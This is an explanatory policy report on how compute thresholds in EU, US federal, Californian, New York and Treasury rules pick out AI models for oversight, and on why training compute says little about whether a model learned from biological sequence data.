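# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and what models are trained on

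## What training compute and training data are

Several AI laws use compute thresholds to determine which models are regulated. If the computation used to train a model exceeds a set number of operations, its developer must give the government information, such as a notification or safety test results. The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that record DNA, RNA and proteins.

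In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs during training, and they warn against confusing it with the computer's speed. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion of these a second. At that rate, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week and take roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

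The count of operations does not depend on what the training data contained.

### How a model learns from tokens

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. The parameters start out more or less random, so the model's output is noise. Training software then repeatedly feeds data through the model, adjusting the parameters a little each time so that the output fits the data better.

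The data come in units called tokens. In English text, a token is a word or part of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, converted 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens. In protein data, a token is usually a single letter that stands for one of the twenty common amino acids that make up proteins, and a whole protein corresponds to a sentence.

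A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next token. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software looks up the token that really came next and computes an error, which is large if the model gave that token a low probability. Averaged over D tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the error (or "loss") is

L = −(1/D) × Σ log p(x_i | the tokens before x_i)

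and every adjustment of the parameters aims to lower L. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the right answer is already there in the text. The same goes for proteins, and *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* gives this as a reason why they suit the method: the databases are huge, and for much of their content nobody has written any annotation. Some protein models learn from a slightly different exercise, in which the software hides letters inside a sequence and the model fills the gaps from both sides. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, learned this way.

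A model learns whatever regularities help reduce its error. In English text, these include spelling, grammar and many facts, because knowing facts helps predict the next word. In protein sequences, they are patterns of which amino acids occur together, and these patterns carry information about how a protein folds and what it does.

The data therefore limit what there is to learn. In *xTrimoPGLM*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a protein model with 100 billion parameters, xTrimoPGLM-100B, on proteins that entered the databases after they had collected its training data. They measured its perplexity, e^L, which can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Blind guessing among the twenty amino acids would score 20. On proteins that were at most 50% identical to anything in the training data, the model scored 10.8 at filling gaps. The same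 model, with the same training compute, scored 6.7 when the limit was 90%, which allowed much closer relatives of the training proteins.

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, they train it on an enormous, broad body of data. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen to fit it to a task. For example, developers made ProstT5 by fine-tuning ProtT5, a general protein model, on 17 million structures to translate between amino-acid sequences and a code for three-dimensional shape (*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, 2026). In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pre-training. The stages have since become harder to tell apart, because developers now get more of a model's ability from what they do after pre-training.

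### Counting the operations

For most language models a short formula gives the training compute to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N. Kaplan and colleagues set out this calculation in 2020. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, gives the formula as one of two ways to estimate compute. In the other, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed,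 the running time and the fraction of the peak speed that they achieved.

For xTrimoPGLM-100B, N is 100 billion (10^11) and D is 1 trillion (10^12), so

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The hardware provides a rough check on the formula's result. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI training, reports in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* that the run used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At peak speed throughout, those chips would have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the formula implies that they averaged 18% of peak. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives 20% to 60% as the normal range for language models. An average just below that range is believable for a five-month run, since some interruptions would be expected.

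The formula ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N must count only the active parameters. These corrections tend to be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and the thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart, so an error of this size is not a concern.

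D counts the tokens processed in training, and a model may process the same token many times. The Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developer had only 61 billion tokens of data but ran through them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and C about 1.5 × 10^23. The training set for xTrimoPGLM held some 200 billion amino acids, so the model processed each one about five times on average. Compute is therefore an indirect measure even of the amount of data, because a large C may come from a large dataset or from many passes over a small one.

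The same amount of training compute can come from a large model and little data, or from a small model and a lot of data. Researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. They report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

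The formula has no term for the content of the tokens. A token adds 6N operations whether it comes from a cookery website or a viral protein. Models with similar compute can therefore have learned entirely different things, as four real examples show. Model A and Model E are the Commission's labels for two language models that it does not name, and ESM2-15B is the largest of Meta's ESM-2 family.

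| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens processed (D) | 6ND, in FLOP | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | text |
| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | 1 trillion | 9 × 10^22 | proteins |
| Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | text |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | proteins |

The fourth column alone is not enough to tell which two of these models can hold a conversation. Fine-tuning makes compute an even poorer guide to what a model can do. If someone trained xTrimoPGLM on a further billion tokens from one narrow field, the extra compute would be at most about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what was already used to train it. The model might become a specialist in that field, but a regulator who tracked only C would see almost no change.

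### Large language models and biological models

The table shows the two kinds of model that matter for biological risk. A large language model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad mixture of data, mostly text and computer code. It can write, program, translate and answer questions, including questions about biology. A biological model is built for biology and trained wholly or mostly on biological data. Many biological models have designs based on those of language models. Researchers call the ones that work on proteins "protein language models", though they don't process or generate English.

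Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biological models and sorted them by task. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. ProGen designs new proteins. HyenaDNA finds the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. Others, such as xTrimoPGLM, learn general patterns before researchers fine-tune them for particular tasks. The categories overlap because researchers often adapt a model built for one task to another.

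Biological models have so far been small by the standards of language models. The largest in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model from three years earlier. By then, the biggest companies regularly used ten or a hundred times more compute to train other models. But the compute used to train biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. Most biological models are also free to download, whereas many leading language models are available only through their owners' services.

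Regulators worry about biological data because it can help people develop both medicines and weapons. A model that predicts how a change to a virus alters its behaviour may help to design a vaccine, but it might also help someone make the virus more dangerous. The 2023 executive order reflected this concern by telling US agencies to review the data they held for security risks, including how someone could use it to train AI systems related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

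Yet most biological data have little to do with any of this. UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, had 252 million entries when Epoch AI examined it. About 97% were proteins of cellular organisms (people, plants, fungi, bacteria and so on) and about 2% were viral, and only some of those viruses are known to cause disease. The 2% is a loose guide to hazard, since some bacteria are dangerous too, but a model can still learn from hundreds of millions of proteins of which very few would concern a security official. Those few are also hard to identify. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, argues that nobody can pick out in advance the data points that would let a model predict, say, greater virulence, and remove them without also losing related predictions that make vaccines safer. On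 this view, the main option is to leave out large amounts of data, which would significantly hinder research.

### What a legal trigger is for

No authority can examine every model, so a legal trigger serves as an easily applied test to pick out the ones worth examining. Compute appeals to legislators partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler describe the compute threshold as an "initial filter". They say that when a model crosses it, the regulator should be alerted and the developer should have to study the model's risks. They think what the developer must then do about those risks should depend mostly on closer study, such as tests of what the model can do.

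A filter is over-inclusive if it catches harmless models and under-inclusive if it misses risky ones. A closer review can clear a harmless model that was caught, but a risky model that was missed never gets that review. Even if a harmless model is cleared, the paperwork may be a heavy burden for a university laboratory, and many biological models come from universities.

Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive. Adjusting the threshold balances these errors as long as risk rises with compute, but if risk also depends on what the data contained, a single threshold can produce both errors at once, and moving it won't eliminate them. If, purely for argument, protein data were the hazard and a law set one threshold of 10^23 FLOP for every kind of model, it would cover Model E, a small model trained on ordinary text, and miss ESM2-15B,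 a protein model. A threshold low enough to cover ESM2-15B would also cover more small text models, and one high enough to exclude Model E would still miss ESM2-15B.

In practice, the amount of compute used to train the largest general-purpose models may indicate something about what their training data contains. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP on a language model has generally trained it on trillions of tokens from the web and from books, and a mixture that broad is likely to include a good deal of biology. Compute indicates much less about the training data of a specialised model, or of a mid-sized one whose developer has added a lot of biological data to the usual text.

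## What a compute threshold measures

General compute thresholds apply to models regardless of their subject. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

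California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares these two laws with a third in Illinois. All three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

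California may soon extend its AI rules beyond models above a compute threshold. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, including independent testing during training and before release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The federal government currently has no such threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, share their safety test results and report how they protected the model from theft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would treat models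 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would periodically examine a company and its models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

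Safety advocates disliked that last provision. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the provision could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
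|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | in force | notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | in force | publish reports and (large developers) a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | takes effect January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | proposed, under revision | submit to independent evaluation |
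| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | revoked January 2025 | notify, share test results, report security measures |

### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds on four main grounds. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities, and therefore with its risks. Developers can calculate it at little expense. They can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. Outsiders can also verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler therefore consider compute suitable for an initial filter but not for the later decision about safeguards.

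They limit it in this way because there is usually a trade-off between how easy a metric is to measure and how closely it tracks risk. The looser the metric, they argue, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. A company loses little by sending an unnecessary notification, but withholding a product unnecessarily could be expensive. They would let the threshold itself trigger a few precautions, as long as the developer may drop them once closer study shows they are unnecessary.

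Other areas of law already have filters of this kind. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. A platform's size justifies the assessment, even though it doesn't make the platform harmful.

Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute thresholds compares compute with other metrics. They agree that some alternatives, such as tests of the finished model, track risk better, but argue that these are too hard to carry out, or come too late, to decide which models deserve attention in the first place. They already accept that compute is a poor proxy for risk, so showing this is not enough to refute them. A critic has to show that compute thresholds miss models that matter, or that a different initial filter would work better.

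### How closely compute tracks capability

Compute is connected to risk through a model's loss and its capability. More compute lowers the loss, and a lower loss tends to bring better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The link between compute and loss has the strongest evidence, from "scaling laws" that researchers have fitted to many training runs. Loss predicts capability less reliably. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although further scaling reversed some of those results, and an ability can appear quite suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The harm a capability causes also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions would cope. Heim and Koessler acknowledge these weaknesses and call compute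 "a very crude proxy for risk".

The computer scientist Sara Hooker went further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that current thresholds will probably fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger, older ones. For example, she ranks Meta's Llama 3 8B above Falcon 180B, which is about seven months older. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24, so Llama 3 8B used roughly a fifth of the compute.

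Heim and Koessler's brief direct reply to Hooker is that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for and does not accurately represent the regulations that contain them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a threshold settles what a developer must do to make a model safe, since in both the AI Act and the executive order it mostly triggered notification and further study. It is a weaker answer to the charge that thresholds go out of date, because even a threshold used as a filter will miss models if its number is obsolete.

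#### Algorithmic progress

Thresholds go out of date mainly because better designs, training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the executive order would have taken 10^25 by early 2026. The estimated range for each halving is five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from about 17 months to nearly four years.

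Heim and Koessler reply that this kind of change is gradual and that regulators can update the threshold. They also distinguish it from evasion: a developer who avoids the rule by training with less compute and the same methods gets a weaker model. That seems right for one developer at a given time, but it fails between developers, because a company with better methods can stay under a threshold that a less skilful rival crosses with a worse model.

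Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. Many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real improvements follow this pattern, the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to changes fastest among the largest models, and a model trained with very little compute is less likely to match them unnoticed.

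#### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation is a more direct way to make a model more capable without a matching increase in its own training compute. A developer has a strong "teacher" model produce answers and then trains a smaller "student" on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. After large-scale reinforcement learning, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. A copy of the same starting model solved 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger model, R1. Much of the copy's skill came from compute spent on R1, and a count limited to the copy's own training would leave that out.

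The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute.

Reinforcement learning has also made pre-training a weaker guide to what the final model can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities, which combines results from many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up began around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing alone doesn't prove that these changes caused the speed-up, but evidence from individual models also suggests they did.

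In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of his company's models over time and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

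These numbers cast doubt on the inference from loss to capability, which Heim and Koessler's argument depends on. They are weaker evidence against compute itself as a measure, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. If a law counts that compute, the total will reflect at least part of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

#### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He said public estimates were typically too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guessed that several Claude Opus models fell below 10^26 and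 that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did not.

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest figure in a chart that Our World in Data released in December 2026. The comparison is loose, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which Claude models belong in it. Still, companies competing at the frontier have recently released models whose training compute differs by a factor of more than nine.

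On a plain reading of California's SB 53, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to it. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it remains a frontier developer and still needs a safety framework, even though most of its recent models would fall below the threshold. It is unclear whether a threshold of 10^25 would cover those models, since the disclosed "considerably less" than 10^26 could be above or below 10^25, though models near the frontier seem more likely to be above it.

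Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, but still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A threshold on a single training run does not count the experiments that made the run efficient, which may have used far more compute than the run did.

### What to count, and when

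A developer can calculate the compute used in one training run fairly easily. Deciding which computations count toward the model's total is harder.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone. They argued that the scaling laws describe pre-training and that later stages used little compute by comparison. The largest they knew of for a language model used about 14% as much as pre-training. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, and recounting for every version would be a heavy burden. But they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which is roughly the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Leaving out the later stages therefore now looks like a mistake, and both laws count them. SB 53 adds up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning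 or other material modification. The AI Act's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written.

Synthetic data can greatly increase the total. A model with N parameters uses about 6N operations to learn from a token and 2N to write one. Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion parameters writes the training text for a student with 10 billion. Each token takes the teacher 2 × 10^12 operations to write and the student 6 × 10^10 to learn from, so writing the text uses about 33 times as much compute as learning from it. If the student took 10^24 FLOP to train, it would be well under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if only its own training counted, but including the teacher's writing would bring the total to about 3.4 × 10^25. This assumes that the student reads each token once. If it read the same text ten times, the ratio would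 fall to about three.

That example also complicates the claim that developers know their compute in advance. Companies plan a single large run carefully because it costs millions of dollars and needs thousands of chips, so they know its compute beforehand, and a regulator can ask for tighter security before training begins. Testing a finished model cannot give such early warning. But a developer may go on improving a model with reinforcement learning for months, and may decide how much to do by watching the results. The total could then cross the threshold during an update that nobody had planned when pre-training began. Developers can still keep a running count and report when they approach the threshold, but this gives the regulator less notice than a plan for one large run would.

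### Checking from outside

Companies that rent out computing power can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler think this gives compute a large advantage over capability tests, which may require access to the model. This advantage depends on someone having access to the records. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to confirm its figures, and a bill for chip time does not show how that time was divided among models and experiments.

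Without such access, outsiders struggle to work out how much compute models used. Epoch AI's database lists 1,102 notable AI models since 1950, and about half have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data. Many of those without one are the newest leading models. Estimates can also be wrong, as those for Claude apparently were. These problems don't refute the claim that outsiders can check compute, because a regulator with legal powers could demand the true numbers. But for now, the public mostly depends on what companies choose to disclose.

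Smaller runs are also harder to notice. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. That is about 39 million chip-hours, or 18,000 chips running for three months. A 10^25 run would need about 1,800 chips for the same time. backslashN worried that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements, because many of them rely on monitoring the large clusters of chips that frontier training was supposed to require.

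### The dispute over 10^25

Another advantage of compute thresholds, according to Heim and Koessler, is that they spare small companies, because only rich ones can afford the largest training runs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thinks the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would not spare them. In October 2026 he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that compliance costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge over smaller ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*,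 2026).

Sacks has a point about cost. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million, not counting staff or experiments. They also reported that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that has continued, the same run costs around $3 million at the end of 2026. Many start-ups can afford that, and more will be able to with each further doubling.

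The comparison with 10^27 is less persuasive. It fits GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that a model can advance the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute. A threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the Claude models of 2026. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's chart is 9.4 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^27 would leave out every model there. A legislator who wants to cover the most capable models therefore has good reason to keep the threshold well below the compute used in the largest runs.

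Heim and Koessler foresaw that algorithmic progress would be a reason to lower a threshold over time, because dangerous capabilities become available for less compute, while cheaper computing would be a reason to raise it, because more small companies would reach it. A single threshold can't be both lowered and raised. California and New York avoid part of the problem by reserving their heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, though this exempts a small company with an unusually capable model from those duties.

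The burden of a low threshold also depends on the duties it triggers. A start-up could easily send a regulator a short notification, but repeated examinations by independent evaluators would be much more demanding. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, duties that heavy need a better justification than a crude number, so there is a case for a 10^25 threshold that triggers only notification and reserves the heavier duties for models that look worrying on closer inspection.

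### Capability and content

Algorithmic progress, distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all make compute a worse measure of a model's general capability. In principle, a regulator could correct for them. Heim and Koessler discuss one correction, "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of compute for the efficiency of the methods used. They think it would track risk better than raw compute but be much harder to measure.

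A perfect measure of effective compute would rank Llama 3 8B above Falcon 180B and fully account for Anthropic's better methods when scoring the Claude models. But it would give the same score to two equally capable general-purpose models trained with the same effective compute, even if one developer had removed everything about virology from the training data and the other had added a large collection of viral sequences and research papers. The second model would have learned far more about viruses.

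The correlation that Heim and Koessler rely on holds for general-purpose models. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose serious risks, and leave these partly to other regulation. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, for instance, was trained with about 1/17 of the compute needed to reach the European threshold and 1/170 of that needed to reach California's. A regulator could not determine from its training compute, even after correcting for training efficiency, whether its training data included dangerous viruses.

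## The lower US threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences

The United States tried to address this problem by considering training data as well as compute. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The order was later rescinded, but a Treasury Department rule on American investment in China uses the same wording and sets the biological threshold at 10^24.

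### The executive order

The order imposed the same reporting duties above either threshold and did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. Both thresholds were temporary and applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions to replace them (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025).

The biological threshold was hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that are useful in a wide range of contexts. A protein model is trained on one narrow kind of data and can do little outside biology. The temporary clause covered "any model" above the thresholds, so its drafters presumably meant to include protein models anyway, but a developer could have argued that these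 models were exempt.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed lasting rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months, and then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal left out biological models above 10^23 operations, which would be "addressed in a separate survey".

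The bureau gave no reason for this, but its estimate of the rule's burden suggests one. It thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and on that basis it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small organisations. It could hardly have certified the same for a threshold of 10^23. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of that size costs about $70,000 in computing, which many university laboratories could afford, and the bureau's definition of a "company" could include academic institutions.

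The bureau sent a first survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. It is unclear whether it ever sent the survey on biological models. The proposal gave no date for that survey, and Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal. In June 2026 he signed a new order on frontier AI that lets developers volunteer a model for 30 days of review by government agencies before release, according to *Five Things*, in the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026).

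The order's controls on physical DNA have lasted better than its controls on models. Companies that sell custom-made DNA to laboratories can screen purchases for dangerous sequences. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that section 4.4 of the order called for assessments of how AI affects biological risk and introduced screening requirements for federally funded research. Trump's Executive Order 14292 again tied federal funding to screening, and his administration's AI Action Plan includes a similar provision, as the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out.

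### The Treasury rule

The Treasury rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), is meant to stop American money and expertise from helping China develop military, intelligence and surveillance technology. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers investments in companies from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Americans who invest in a company there that develops certain AI systems must notify Treasury. If the system falls into a more serious category, they may not invest at all.

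Some systems fall under the rule because of their purpose, whatever their compute. These include systems designed for military use, and Treasury added wording to make clear that this covers the design of biological weapons. For other systems, the outcome depends on training compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Most models | Models trained on primarily biological sequence data |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | notify | notify |
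| 10^24 to 10^25 | notify | prohibited |
| above 10^25 | prohibited | prohibited |

The data-share test therefore matters only between 10^24 and 10^25. Under the executive order it mattered all the way from 10^23 to 10^26.

Treasury had published several possible thresholds and asked for comments. Several commenters wanted the general prohibition to start at 10^26, the least restrictive option. One commenter recommended 10^24 for the biological threshold. Another thought separate regulations on the use of biological sequence data would work better. A third wanted to require only notification, arguing that the link between compute and biological risk was inconclusive, that life-sciences research is largely open-source, and that notifications would help the government understand these models.

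Treasury set the threshold at 10^24 operations after considering the executive order's thresholds, the likely growth in compute, and the models that already existed at each level. It wrote that its thresholds for prohibited investments covered a number of models from countries of concern, including some trained primarily on biological data.

It did not name them, and published figures make it hard to tell which models it meant. One candidate is xTrimoPGLM-100B, developed by Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese biotechnology company. The 6ND formula puts it below the threshold, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but an estimate based on hardware could put it above. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 30% to 50% of peak speed as typical for large training runs, and at 30% the chips used to train xTrimoPGLM-100B would have performed just over 10^24 operations. Judged on this model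 alone, an American investment in BioMap would require notification under the formula's estimate but be illegal under the hardware estimate. The formula is probably more accurate, since it doesn't require guessing what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

Investors have to make these judgements about somebody else's model. Treasury holds them responsible for what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and expects them to seek contractual assurances where they can. A company may be willing to disclose roughly how much compute it used but more reluctant to reveal its exact data mixture, which can be a valuable trade secret.

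If a Chinese company fine-tunes another developer's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use, that alone does not bring its investors under the rule's AI provisions, unless the use is on a short list that includes military work and the control of robots. But Treasury counts a company that sells the fine-tuned model as developing an AI system if it repurposes the model, improves its capabilities or removes its safeguards.

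Congress has since written the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the defence bill that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (White & Case, *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*). The act extends the restrictions to more technologies and to countries such as Russia and Iran, but leaves the technical details to Treasury (Steptoe, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*). Treasury must issue new regulations by 13 March 2027, and the existing rule applies until they take effect (Orrick, *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments*, 2025).

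Treasury proposed the new regulations in October 2026, in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, and is taking comments until 7 December. They would cover biotechnology for the first time (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). They would also prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). If the final version is that broad, the legality of investing in a Chinese AI developer will no longer depend on compute, and a separate biological threshold will have little effect on such investments. For now, the threshold of 10^24 remains in force.

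### What "primarily" could mean

Neither the executive order's clause nor the Commerce proposal defined "primarily", and Treasury did not explain the word when discussing its thresholds. In the same document, Treasury declined to define "design" and "joint venture" and relied on their plain English meaning. The plain meaning of "primarily" leaves much room for interpretation.

"Primarily" could mean more than half of the training data, or more than any other single kind. Epoch AI took it to mean a majority, but called this "one interpretation" of the order.

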